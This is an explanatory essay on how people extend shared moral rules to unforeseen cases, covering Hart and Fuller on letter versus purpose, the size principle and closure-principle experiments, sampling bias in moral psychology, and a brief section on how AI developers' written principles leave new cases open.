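# How people differ in extending moral rules to new cases, and which pattern an AI should follow

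## Why a shared rule leaves new cases open

Moral rules such as "do not lie", "keep your promises" and "do not kill" each apply to an open-ended range of situations, but people learn them from a few examples and a brief explanation. When a situation comes up that nobody had in mind, each person has to extend the rule to it, and people who accept the same rule often extend it differently. An extension pattern is the regular way a person or group extends rules to new cases. Legal philosophers, psychologists and anthropologists have all studied these patterns, which now also matter in practice because companies write principles for AI systems to follow.

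Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, illustrate the difficulty with a household rule. John wants to keep his flat clean, so he hangs a sign on the front door saying that no shoes are allowed in the house. Four friends visit. One arrives in dirty boots and clearly breaks the rule, while another has clean bare feet and clearly follows it. The third wants to try on a brand-new pair of shoes that have never touched the street, which would break the rule as worded but do the floor no harm. The fourth has been walking barefoot in the mud and would dirty the floor without breaking the rule as worded. In these last two cases, the rule's wording conflicts with its purpose of keeping the flat clean, which lawyers call a conflict between the letter and the spirit of a rule.

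### Why examples and words run out

Suppose a guest has never seen the sign. All she knows is that John turned away the dirty boots and welcomed the clean bare feet. Four different rules fit what she has seen:

| Rule the guest might infer | Dirty boots | Clean bare feet | New shoes | Muddy bare feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shoes | forbidden | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| No dirt | forbidden | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
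| No shoes and no dirt | forbidden | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| No dirty shoes | forbidden | allowed | allowed | allowed |

If there are $n$ kinds of case and a learner knows the verdict on $k$ of them, then $2^{n-k}$ rules agree with everything she knows. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 kinds of case, so a learner who knows the verdicts on twenty of them is left with $2^{1004}$ candidate rules. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, call this the underdetermination problem, meaning that what teachers tell a learner never settles what she should do in a situation they did not specify.

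Real learners do not search through all those candidates. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), imagined a father who takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy could wonder whether he must use the same hand, whether the hat has to go under the seat, or whether he may put it back on once inside. He relies on common sense and on what he knows adults think important. Learners use background expectations like these to decide what the examples leave open, and two learners may not have the same expectations.

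Stating a rule in words narrows the ways people can extend it, but Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that words and examples together still leave room for a learner to go on in an unexpected way. In his example, a teacher trains a pupil to continue number series, and the pupil passes every test up to 1000. Told to keep adding two beyond that, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. Perhaps he naturally hears "add two" as other people would hear "add two up to 1000, four up to 2000, six up to 3000". Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because they fit his reading too, and he can interpret any further explanation in his own way. Saul Kripke developed the puzzle in 1982 with an invented operation called quaddition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality*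 (2022) explains it, quaddition gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, her past answers fit addition and quaddition equally well. Wittgenstein's own answer was that following a rule is a practice, in which people with the same training, in a community with a settled custom, go on alike without interpreting anything. Philosophers still dispute whether anything about a person makes it true that she meant addition all along, but the study of moral rules needs only the more modest point that agreement on new cases depends on shared training and shared reactions. People's moral training varies more than their training in arithmetic, which is close to uniform.

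Hart calls the everyday version of this problem open texture. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers cars. Bicycles, roller skates and aeroplanes share some features with cars and lack others, so whoever applies the rule has to decide whether the resemblance is close enough in the respects that matter. Hart thought this was a choice, even when the person making it has good reasons. More careful drafting would not remove the need for it, because rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they have not foreseen. The makers of the park rule decided that peace and quiet justified excluding cars, but until a child turns up with an electric toy car, they have not decided whether it also justifies spoiling the child's fun. Maxims for interpreting rules give limited help, since they also consist of general words that need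 interpreting. Hart still thought that plain cases recur all the time and that some rules have few doubtful ones. Lawmakers can forbid killing outright and list a few exceptions, such as self-defence, because so little outweighs the protection of life.

### What a person has to settle

To extend a rule is to make up to five choices, mostly without noticing.

- Which acts does the rule cover? Slippers and roller skates both test the word "shoes". A rule against dirtying the floor may or may not cover a guest who stands by while a dog does it.
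- Whom does it bind or protect? John's guests, certainly. It is less clear that the sign binds John himself, a plumber or a two-year-old. With moral rules the question is often whether strangers or animals have the same protection as neighbours. Together with the choice of acts, this fixes the rule's scope.
- What default holds for cases that nobody listed? To use an example from Stegall and colleagues, a child who hears "you can't play in the living room" may infer that every other room is fine, while a child who hears "you can play in the living room" may infer that no other room is. Such defaults are closure principles.
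- Does wording or purpose govern when they part? Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, pressed this question on Hart with the case of a working wartime truck that some citizens want to mount in the park as a memorial. It is plainly a vehicle, and it endangers nobody.
- When is an exception justified? A paramedic runs into John's flat in her boots. One can hold that she broke the rule and was right to, or that the rule never applied to her.

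People can reach the same verdict for different reasons and then disagree about the next case. One of John's friends might accept the paramedic keeping her boots on because she is not a guest, and another because a life is at stake. They would disagree about a plumber who comes to fix a dripping tap, because the plumber is not a guest but no life is at stake.

### Three ways to disagree

Two people differ in how they extend a rule only if they agree on the rule and the facts but still reach different verdicts. Two friends who argue about the new shoes may hold different rules. One of them may think that guests take off their shoes out of respect for the household, so it doesn't matter whether the soles are clean. They may also see the facts differently, if one suspects that the soles picked up grit in the shop. But if they agree that the rule is "no shoes", that John made it to keep the floor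 clean and that these soles are spotless, and still disagree about whether the shoes are allowed inside, then they are extending the rule differently.

One could describe Wittgenstein's pupil as holding a different rule or as extending the same rule differently, so we need a convention for telling the two apart. A workable convention is that two people hold the same rule when they would state it in the same words, give it the same purpose and agree on the clear cases.

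By that standard, one of the experiments by Struchiner and colleagues comes close to isolating extension. They told 272 volunteers about a restaurant owner who banned dogs to spare customers the nuisance after one had jumped, run about and barked. The volunteers judged whether various visitors had broken the rule and separately rated, on seven-point scales, whether each animal was a dog and whether it bothered other customers. A guide dog averaged 6.45 for being a dog and 2.52 for being a bother, so the volunteers broadly agreed about the facts. Yet 48% said the guide dog's owner had broken the rule and 52% said the owner had not. Differences in perceived nuisance explain little of this sort of split. In seven of the eight cases tested, the correlation between seeing a nuisance and seeing a violation ran from .02 to .21, so perceived nuisance accounted for less than 5% of the variation in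 judgments of violation. However, the design doesn't rule out the influence of a second rule, because many countries give guide dogs a legal right of entry and some volunteers may have had that law in mind.

Court cases are cleaner examples because the text of the law is fixed and a trial settles the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses the English case of Garner v Burr (1951). Parliament had made it an offence to use a vehicle on the road without pneumatic tyres. Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on his chicken coop and towed it down the road behind his tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not think a chicken coop was a vehicle, though their reasons have not survived. The appeal court reversed the decision. The Lord Chief Justice reasoned that the regulations were partly meant to protect road surfaces, which iron wheels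 damage, so the coop was a vehicle for the purposes of the Act. Nobody disputed what Burr had towed or which statute applied, and both courts seem to have believed they were following it.

Many studies of moral judgment cannot show why people's verdicts differ. A survey might describe an emergency and ask only what the person in it should do. If respondents in two countries answer differently, they might hold different rules, have different beliefs about whether the rescue would work, or extend a common rule in different ways. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to give everyone the same rule, ideally an invented one, and ask what they believe about the facts separately from asking for their verdict.

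### Whose judgments the studies record

Most of the evidence also comes from a narrow part of humanity. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, objected that behavioural scientists made broad claims about human psychology from studies of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. The paper became famous, but practice barely changed. Awad (2025), in *Digital pathways beyond Western-centric participants*, reports that 9% of the samples in *Psychological Science* in the first three months of 2023 came from outside the West, compared with 10% in both 2014 and 2017. British journals seem somewhat more diverse. Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026), in *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, examined 1,293 samples from five of them and found that 67.6% were Western and 18.6% were not. Most of the remaining samples had no country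 listed, and the researchers suspect that many of those were Western too.

Psychologists often study North American university students because students cost little to recruit and are used to taking part in experiments, and because most psychologists trained in North America, as *Culture and Attention* points out. Online panels have partly replaced students, but Petrutiu and colleagues note that panel members tend to be younger, more educated, more liberal and less religious than other people in their countries.

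Recruiting participants abroad only partly solves the problem. *Just wrong?* (2023) reports tests in China and India of moral dumbfounding, in which people stand by a moral verdict that they cannot give reasons for. Every participant either was recruited through a university or had a degree. Awad warns that highly educated people in non-Western countries resemble Western participants, so such samples can understate how much cultures differ. The questions may also be biased, since *Morality through the lens of Confucian heritage countries* (2024) traces moral psychology's concepts and methods, as well as its participants, to Western settings. Findings about how "people" extend moral rules are therefore usually about educated people, most of them Western, and when such studies find little variation between cultures, the true variation may well be larger.

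### The same gap in AI systems

The developers of language models, which are AI systems trained on text, are in John's position. They write down principles, and users then bring the model cases that no drafter foresaw. According to *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), different readings of a single principle can make a model's behaviour inconsistent. When magistrates and judges read "vehicle" differently, an appeal court can publicly impose one reading and give reasons. The paper points out that the usual process for training a model to follow principles has no comparable safeguard.

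If nothing else settles how a model should read a principle, its training does so by default. The researchers behind constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns from a written list of principles, saw this problem when they experimented with the very broad principle of doing what is good for humanity. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes their acknowledgment that the model's interpretation of it "will necessarily be culture-bound" and will probably vary by language and era. If John reads his own sign oddly, he inconveniences a few friends, but a widely used model can repeat an odd reading in a great many conversations, including some with people whose communities would have extended the principle differently.

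## Experiments on how people learn the scope of a new rule

Psychologists study how people extend a new rule by inventing one, giving participants a few examples of violations and asking which other acts would also break it. The rule is new to all participants and they see the same examples, so any disagreement about the other acts most likely comes from their prior expectations. The philosopher Shaun Nichols and several co-authors have run many of these experiments to explain why people tend to read a new rule narrowly. Their explanation also implies that people with different backgrounds should read the same rule differently.

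### Why a few examples favour a narrow reading

Suppose a nursery teacher has a rule about toys on the floor. On a narrow reading, it forbids children to put toys there. On a wide reading, it also forbids them to leave a toy there when they could pick it up. If the room has ten toys, a child can break the narrow rule in ten ways. She can break the wide rule in those ten ways and in ten more, by walking past a toy that someone else has dropped. The teacher then points out three violations, and in all three a child has put a toy on the floor. Both readings fit these examples, but under the wide reading half of the possible violations involve walking past a toy, so it would be something of a coincidence that none of the three did.

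The size principle puts a number on that coincidence. If the examples are a random draw from everything the rule forbids, then a reading $h$ that covers $|h|$ possible violations gives each of them a probability of $1/|h|$. The probability of $n$ independent examples is therefore $(1/|h|)^n$, as long as $h$ covers them all. For the three toys,

$$\frac{P(\text{examples} \mid \text{narrow})}{P(\text{examples} \mid \text{wide})} = \frac{(1/10)^3}{(1/20)^3} = 8.$$

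A child who began by thinking the two readings equally likely should now favour the narrow one by 8 to 1, a probability of about 0.89. Each further example of the same kind doubles the odds. A single example of the other kind, such as a scolding for walking past a toy, rules out the narrow reading.

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020), in *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, give a purer example with dice. Someone rolls a die eight times and gets 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4 and 1. A ten-sided die could produce those rolls, but a four-sided die is $(10/4)^8$, or about 1,500, times as likely to do so.

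People can differ in whether they assume the examples are a random draw and in the odds they start with. A teacher may notice only the children who put toys down, because walking past a toy is hard to spot. Her examples would then look the same whichever rule she had in mind, and a child who suspected this would have no reason to move from even odds. The table shows how probable the narrow reading becomes for three children who all assume a random draw but start with different odds.

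| Starting odds, narrow to wide | After one example | After three | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 1 to 8 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 to 50 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.39 |

After three examples, the first child is fairly sure that she is allowed to walk past a toy and the third is fairly sure that she isn't, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning. They would agree if they saw enough examples, but people seldom see enough examples of a moral rule.

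### Producing an outcome and letting it happen

*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) used the size principle to explain how most people understand an everyday moral rule like "do not steal". They take it to forbid them to steal, but not to require them to minimize the total number of thefts by anyone. Such a rule is act-based, meaning that it forbids bringing about an outcome but not merely letting it happen. A utilitarian rule, which is based only on results, would not make this distinction.

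Nichols later made the argument part of a general theory of moral learning in *Rational rules* (2021). May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains how the size principle applies. My own broken promises are a subset of all broken promises, so a rule against breaking my promises is narrower than a rule to minimise promise-breaking in general. Children hear almost entirely about things they did or might do. Those examples fit both rules, so the size principle favours the narrower one. The same reasoning applies to the difference between intended and merely foreseen harm. A rule against intended harm covers making a classmate cry to create a diversion, but not making him cry as a side effect of setting off the fire alarm. A wider rule against foreseen harm covers both.

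May also points out that many ordinary rules are wide. People wrong each other by not paying debts, not answering emails and forgetting birthdays. The theory can allow for such rules, since a child who hears someone blamed for forgetting a birthday has an example that an act-based reading does not cover. But the theory then has to explain the wide rules as fully as the narrow ones.

Participants in the 2016 experiments needed very little evidence. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that people inferred an act-based rule from a single violation in which someone intentionally caused the outcome. The size principle alone may not explain this. In the nursery case, one example yields odds of only 2 to 1. Unless participants thought the wide rule covered vastly more cases than the narrow one, they probably leaned towards act-based rules before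 they saw any examples.

Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn this tendency rather than being born with it, because most of the rules they have learned are act-based and they expect the next one to be similar. Such an expectation about a whole class of rules is an overhypothesis, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who illustrated it with bags of marbles. Someone who opens several bags and finds that each holds marbles of a single colour comes to expect the same of the next bag, so one blue marble from it is enough to conclude that the rest are blue.

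Ayars and Nichols tested the idea by varying the rules people learned first. In one study, some participants learned three act-based rules, and others learned three "consequence-based" rules, which forbade both causing an outcome and allowing it. Everyone then learned a new rule. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think the new rule also forbade allowing the outcome. In a second study, participants who had learned three consequence-based rules were more likely to read a new rule as consequence-based than those who had learned only one. In a third, participants saw only examples of laws. Some punished deliberate acts, while others imposed strict liability, which holds people responsible even for accidents. Participants who had seen the strict-liability laws were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents.

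If a few invented rules can change how people interpret the next one, the many rules people learn growing up should too. Someone from a community that holds people to account for accidental harm should be more likely to assume that a new rule covers accidents than someone from a community that excuses them. Nobody appears to have tested this by teaching the same invented rule in several societies and checking whether people's interpretations depend on the rules they grew up with. Such a test would also have to measure the local rules, because a difference between two countries might otherwise only reflect different beliefs about how teachers choose their examples.

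### Whom a rule covers

Rules also vary in which people they bind or protect. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Mbuti of central Africa thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers. Psychologists call a rule parochial if it applies only to certain groups and inclusive if it applies to everyone. A parochial rule can be harmless, like the rule that only cashiers may take money out of the till.

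Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, studied how people decide between the two. They showed 480 adults, recruited online, an island of about a hundred cartoon characters in two groups, Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then showed four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, each labelled as breaking the rule. Participants judged whether other individuals were breaking it too, including a ribbon-wearer from the other group and a purple, spiky visitor called a Zorg. Participants then repeated the task with hats.

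The researchers varied the size of the group that supplied the violations. Under an inclusive rule, four violations in a row from that group would be very unlikely if it made up only 20% of the island, but unsurprising if it made up 80%. The last column gives the share of inclusive answers that Partington and colleagues' model predicts for a learner who initially thinks the rule is as likely to be inclusive as not.

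| Share of the island in the group with the violations | Applied the rule to the other group | Applied it to the visitor | Predicted from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 42% | under 1% |
| 50% | 39% | 48% | 6% |
| 80% | 48% | 53% | 29% |

Adults therefore responded to group size in the direction that the size principle predicts, but they were much more inclusive than the model. Anyone who generalises at all must start with some lean toward the inclusive reading. The parochial reading always fits the examples and always covers a smaller group, so a learner who started with even odds would never prefer the inclusive one. Partington and colleagues suggest that people may hold a general expectation, or overhypothesis, that rules apply broadly unless they learn otherwise, though the experiment can't confirm this.

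Participants also differed from one another. When the two groups were equal in size, 45% of the usable sets of answers confined the rule to the group with the violations, while 37% extended it to everyone, including the visitor. Participants may have started with very different expectations. Four violations from a 20% minority favour a parochial rule by $5^4$, or 625 to 1. If participants chose the reading that seemed more likely to them, the 28% who still extended the rule to the other group must have started with odds of more than 625 to 1 in favour of an inclusive rule. By the same reasoning, 39% started above 16 to 1 and 48% above about 2.4 to 1.

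Starting odds that extreme are hard to believe for a rule about ribbons. Many participants may instead have doubted that the four examples were drawn at random, or may have been guessing. Their average confidence that they knew the rule was between 4.4 and 5.1 on a seven-point scale. Each participant saw only one set of proportions, so the data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

The researchers then gave the task to 120 children aged five to eight, using only the 20% and 80% islands. Group size made almost no difference to the verdicts of five- and six-year-olds, who applied the rule to everyone in 62% of usable sets of answers when the violations came from the minority and 58% when they came from the majority. Seven- and eight-year-olds behaved more like adults, with corresponding figures of 24% and 55%. The younger children may have understood more than their verdicts showed,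 since those who could state the rule did take group size into account. The study compared different children at one point in time, so it does not show how any individual child changes.

A rule about ribbons is also morally neutral. Partington and colleagues cite earlier work in which children treated moral rules as applying to everyone and conventional rules as applying only within a group, so people may well start with different expectations about a rule that concerns harm. The researchers do not extend their findings to other cultures, but they note that children in the United States and Singapore have responded differently to violations of social and moral norms, and that their model could help compare such differences.

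### What people assume about unlisted cases

The two closure principles are natural liberty, under which people may do whatever the rules do not forbid, and residual prohibition, under which they may do only what the rules permit.

Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, proposed that people infer from the kind of rule a teacher chooses to state whether actions the rules don't mention are allowed. A helpful teacher who knows the whole system will give the shorter list, which is the prohibitions if nearly everything is allowed and the permissions if nearly everything is forbidden. So a learner who hears only prohibitions can reasonably conclude that everything else is allowed, and one who hears only permissions can conclude that everything else is forbidden.

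Stegall and colleagues repeated the "rules of mice" experiment with 80 adults, who read about a farm with a red, a blue, a yellow and a green barn and a rule book containing just two rules. For half of the participants, the rules allowed mice to visit the red barn and the yellow barn. For the other half, the rules prohibited mice from visiting them. Everyone then rated how permissible it was for a mouse called Marky to visit the green barn, which the rules didn't mention, on a scale from 1 to 6, with higher numbers meaning more permissible. The average rating was 1.93 after two permissions and 5.74 after two prohibitions.

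In the original experiments, Nichols and Gaus also gave some participants one rule of each kind. These participants still tended to infer natural liberty, which suggests that liberty is the default when the evidence is balanced. The tendency was weaker when the unlisted act might cause harm. People who learn the same moral rules may therefore disagree about whether an unlisted act is permitted because they disagree about whether it is risky.

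Obligations leave more room for disagreement. "Mice must visit the red barn" implies that they may visit it, but doesn't logically determine whether they may visit the green barn. Stegall and colleagues gave two such rules to another 40 adults. They also tested children aged four to six on all three kinds of rule, using simpler language ("okay", "not okay" and "have to").

| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Adults' mean rating of the green barn (6 = permissible) | Children who said the green barn was okay |
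|---|---|---|
| Two permissions | 1.93 | 11 of 34 |
| Two prohibitions | 5.74 | 25 of 35 |
| Two obligations | 4.02 | 10 of 33 |

After hearing obligations, adults leaned towards liberty and children towards prohibition. Most adults seem to have reasoned that a mouse that had met its obligations could go where it liked, while most children seem to have concluded that it should do only what it had to. Stegall and colleagues suggest that young children are strict about norms in general, or that they confuse what someone ought to do with what she can do.

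Adults split over what obligations imply about a new case. Their mean answer of 4.02 did not differ reliably from the midpoint of the six-point scale, although, when asked separately, they tended to reject the idea that the green barn was forbidden. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 2.27, close to the maximum possible of about 2.5, so many adults must have chosen answers near opposite ends of the scale. After two prohibitions, with the same farm and the same question, the standard deviation was only 1.08, which means adults largely agreed.

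The children's figures come from an interim sample of 103. The completed study, *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2026), tested 115 adults and 120 children. It found that until the age of five, children who learned what was forbidden remained restrictive about the unlisted case, whereas adults took it to be allowed. Young children can therefore differ from adults even on prohibitions, which adults find the easiest to interpret.

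Culture might produce a similar split among adults. Stegall and colleagues suspect that the Western emphasis on autonomy encourages people to consider themselves free once they have met their obligations. In "tight" cultures, which have strict norms and enforce them, adults might instead assume that a list of duties also limits what else they may do. This prediction remains untested, though a researcher could test it with two sentences about barns.

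### When a learned rule conflicts with saving more lives

The mice had no reason to visit the green barn apart from the rules. In *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’*, Kusev, Martin and colleagues (2025) studied how people apply a newly learned rule when a new case gives them a strong reason to depart from it. Participants imagined that kidnappers had taken two groups hostage and would let them save one. Each group was shown as the face of a die, with small human figures inside the spots. One die might have two spots with six people in each, and the other six spots with two people in each, so that both groups had twelve people.

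Over 30 rounds, some participants received feedback that it was correct to save the group on the die with fewer, fuller spots, and others that it was correct to save the group on the die with more spots. A third set received no feedback. In the first experiment, with 130 people, both rules were easy to learn, and participants kept following them for 20 more rounds without feedback. These rounds used the same story with new pairs of dice, so participants had extended the rules only to very similar cases.

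In the second experiment, 240 people went through the same training, but in the final 20 rounds one group was larger. When the learned rule favored the smaller group, participants saved the larger one 66% of the time after training on one rule and 67% after training on the other. Kusev and colleagues conclude that a well-established principle of saving more lives overrides a recently learned rule.

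Training still made participants less likely to save the larger group, by roughly 20 percentage points. Those who had received no feedback saved it 89% and 85% of the time in the same two tests. Trained participants also varied widely in how far they abandoned the rule. Those who had followed it most consistently during training were the least likely to save the larger group when doing so conflicted with the rule, with correlations of −.63 and −.71. Kusev and colleagues interpret these correlations as a sign of switching, but they fit better with the idea that people who had learned the rule well tended to stick to it.

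The training did not show whether the rule applied when the numbers were unequal. All 30 examples fitted both "always save the group with more spots" and "save the group with more spots if the numbers are equal" equally well. A participant who adopted the second reading and then saved the larger group did not break the rule. The size principle favors the second reading because it covers fewer cases. The experiment cannot show how many participants thought they were making an exception and how many thought the rule did not apply.

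The rule about spots also had no purpose, so participants had little to weigh against a human life. People might be less willing to break rules such as "do not kill". Kusev and colleagues acknowledge that their abstract rules may not represent real moral ones. The experimenter also provided the feedback, whereas in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* participants learned from how their own choices turned out.

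### Innate grammar, emotion and group bias

Nichols and his co-authors proposed that people learn the scope of rules by statistical inference. The main earlier explanations were an innate moral grammar and emotion. Many psychologists had favoured a built-in group bias as the explanation for rules that apply only to some groups.

The theory of moral grammar is modeled on Noam Chomsky's linguistics. Its proponents, such as the legal scholar John Mikhail, point out that people have subtle views about the duty to rescue, unreasonable risks and side effects, although hardly anyone teaches these distinctions to children. Recorded conversations suggest that parents rarely explain moral rules and mostly instruct young children with "no!" and "don't!". Mikhail argues that part of this moral grammar must be innate, because children's conclusions go so far beyond what they hear. Nichols replies that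 a child who applies the size principle can learn a good deal from a few scoldings.

The overhypothesis studies partly support that reply. They show that experience can shift the preference for act-based rules, but not that experience created the preference, because an innate preference that people can override would produce the same results. Defenders of the learning theory also have to explain why most rules were act-based in the first place. Nichols argues that such rules are easier to follow and enforce. As May observes, a nativist could give the same explanation and add that evolution built the preference in.

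Children must also already understand agents, intentions and causes before they can compare "putting" with "leaving", and they must be considering the right readings of the rule. In Partington and colleagues' model, the learner chooses between only two readings. The rules in these experiments are also far simpler than those of self-defence or negligence, which require people to compare what someone did with what they could have done. Nobody has shown that children could learn rules that complex from examples and the size principle alone.

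Closure principles are a better test, because Mikhail treats natural liberty as part of the innate grammar, while Nichols thinks people can learn it from the way others teach. Adults switched between liberty and prohibition after reading two sentences, which we would not expect if the default were innate and fixed. The results from children are also hard to reconcile with the nativist view. If liberty were the default from birth, the youngest children should apply it most readily, but those under five were restrictive even after hearing only prohibitions. A nativist could answer that the principle matures with age, as some innate abilities do. Mikhail co-authored both studies of children, so this evidence does not come only from one side of the dispute.

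People can infer the scope of a rule without emotion. Participants drew fine distinctions about rules involving ribbons and barns, which arouse little feeling, whereas the emotional account attributes such distinctions to the alarm or disgust people feel at the thought of certain acts. Emotion may still influence the result when a case is upsetting. The finding that possible harm weakens natural liberty could reflect unease or a sensible guess that a dangerous act is more likely to be against the rules.

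The case for group bias rests partly on experiments by Steven Roberts and colleagues. They told children, for example, that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones, and most children then said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat a red berry. The researchers suggested that people fairly automatically treat a group's habits as rules for its members. On Partington and colleagues' island, however, both groups wore ribbons equally often in every version, so a bias triggered by group habits would have produced the same answers each time. But the answers changed with the size of the group, and the youngest children were the most inclusive.

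These results show that people can arrive at parochial rules without a group bias, but they don't rule out the bias in other settings. "Hibbles eat red berries" is a general statement about a kind of creature, so it may lead children to think in terms of groups in a way that four labelled violations do not. Partington and colleagues also asked about strangers on an imaginary island, where participants had no group of their own to favour. Real disputes over whom a rule protects usually involve people's own group, as they did for the Mbuti.

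May adds that people sometimes widen a rule without seeing any new examples of it. American attitudes towards gay people changed within a few decades, across age groups and religious denominations, and May doubts that this happened because an authority announced that "love thy neighbour" covered gay people too. Many people found that a child, friend or colleague they already loved was gay, and could not reconcile their respect for that person with their rejection of other gay people. They extended the rule to make their convictions consistent, a process that the experiments with ribbons and barns did not test.

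## Experiments on the wording and the purpose of a rule

The rules about ribbons and barns had no stated purpose, so participants could disagree only about what the examples covered. Most rules people live by have a purpose, and people usually have some idea what it is. In other experiments, researchers tell every participant the wording of a rule, its purpose and the facts of a new case, and ask whether somebody broke the rule. Participants who still disagree can't be doing so because they saw different examples or learned different facts, so these experiments are the most direct evidence on how people extend rules.

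### From a park sign to an experiment

Fuller used the memorial truck to answer Hart's claim that a rule's words settle the plain cases. Hart thought nobody needs moral reasoning to see that "no vehicles in the park" excludes an ordinary car. According to Fuller, the car looks like an easy case only because we have already assumed what the rule is for, such as keeping visitors safe. Given that purpose, he thought, the park should obviously admit the truck.

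Hart was a legal positivist, meaning he thought one could find out what the law is without deciding what is morally right. If people always need to consider a rule's moral purpose to apply it, law and morality are harder to separate. Struchiner and colleagues observe that the dispute also depended on how people who apply rules actually think, a factual question that could not be settled by thought experiments.

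They therefore turned the dispute into a two-by-two design that varies whether an act breaks the rule's wording and whether it defeats the rule's purpose. Hart and Fuller would agree about John's guest in dirty boots, who does both, and his guest with clean bare feet, who does neither. They would disagree about the guest in new shoes, who breaks only the wording, and the guest with muddy bare feet, who defeats only the purpose. If Hart was right about how people think, more of them should see a violation in the wording-only case than in the purpose-only case, and if Fuller was right, the reverse should hold. Researchers have since given vignettes of this kind to language models, as in *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025).

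### How much the wording counts

Two hundred volunteers judged rules against shoes in a house, vehicles in a park, sleeping at a station and phones in class. They saw a violation in about 62% of cases that went against only a rule's wording and 22% of cases that went against only its purpose. Those with legal training showed the same pattern. Struchiner and colleagues' restaurant experiment, in which volunteers split over the guide dog, had a similar result. Ninety per cent said a customer broke the "no dogs" rule by bringing in a dog so quiet that it passed for a teddy bear in her purse, although they thought it bothered hardly anyone. Only 27% said the same of a robot dog, which they thought was much more of a nuisance.

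The figures of 62% and 22% also give a rough idea of how people differed. A guest can read John's sign in four ways. She may think that an act violates the rule if it breaks the wording, if it defeats the purpose, if it does either, or only if it does both. Let $W$, $P$, $E$ and $B$ be the shares of answers that follow each reading. People who go by the wording or by either test will object to the new shoes, and people who go by the purpose or by either test will object to the muddy feet, so

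$$W + E = 0.62, \qquad P + E = 0.22, \qquad W + P + E + B = 1.$$

It follows that $W - P = 0.40$ and $B = 0.16 + E$. So at least 40% of answers fit the view that only the wording matters, at least 16% fit the lenient view that only dirty shoes break the rule, and at most 22% fit Fuller's view that the purpose alone decides. These percentages describe answers, not fixed types of people, because the same participant may read a park rule strictly and a house rule loosely.

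In a later experiment by Struchiner and colleagues with 364 people, the wording counted for more than the purpose only when participants also had to say whether the person in the story was morally to blame. These participants rated violations at 4.58 out of 7 in wording-only cases and 3.45 in purpose-only cases. Participants who did not have to rate blame gave ratings of 3.46 and 3.54, which is no real difference. The researchers suggest that people avoid giving the same information twice. After answering a question about blame, people assume that the question about the rule must be about something else, so they turn to the wording. If they are asked only about the rule, they may put their moral opinion into that answer.

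Another of their experiments used 24 borderline cases. In one, after a crash, Congress bans sending text messages while driving. A driver called Felipe later dictates messages to his phone, which turns his speech into text, and causes a serious accident. Separate groups judged whether Felipe and the other characters had broken the rule, whether they had done what its words described, and whether they deserved blame. Across the 24 cases, ratings of rule-breaking correlated at .55 with ratings of the wording and .61 with ratings of blame. Opinions about Felipe varied widely (mean 3.11, standard deviation 2.15), whereas everyone who judged a case about a 60 km/h speed limit gave it the maximum of 7. Only about ten people judged each case, so the spread for any single case is a rough estimate.

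People may also disagree about what a rule's words cover. In the restaurant experiment, volunteers disagreed widely about whether a stuffed dog was a dog, and 44% said that it broke the rule. In *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside*, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2022) tested how 4,500 Americans and a sample of law students apply the conventions that courts use to interpret legal language, such as the convention that a general word at the end of a list covers only things like those already listed. They found that ordinary readers often narrow a rule's words to fit the context instead of taking them literally. A person who lets a child's toy car into the park may therefore think she is following the wording, though an experimenter would record her as overriding it.

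### Whose purpose people follow

Judges who depart from the wording of a law usually say they are following its purpose. In 2019 the High Court of Ireland refused citizenship to Roderick Jones, an Australian. The law required a year's "continuous residence", which the court took to mean not leaving the country even for a day. The Court of Appeal called this too literal and allowed up to six weeks of travel. Such a decision could rest on what the lawmakers intended or on what the judges found reasonable. Experiments with well-meant rules can't separate these explanations, because participants share the rule-maker's aim.

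Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, invented rules with immoral purposes to test whether people defer to the rule-maker's aim or follow their own moral judgment. They ran six experiments with 2,473 people in all. In the first, 127 students on an introductory law course in Ireland read about rules made for either a good or a bad reason. For example, a power plant restricted its control room to trained staff, either for safety or to hide cruel research on radiation. In the second version, a human rights activist completed the training and entered the room to expose the research. People who defer to the rule-maker's aim should say that the activist broke the rule, while people who follow their own moral judgment should say that the activist did not.

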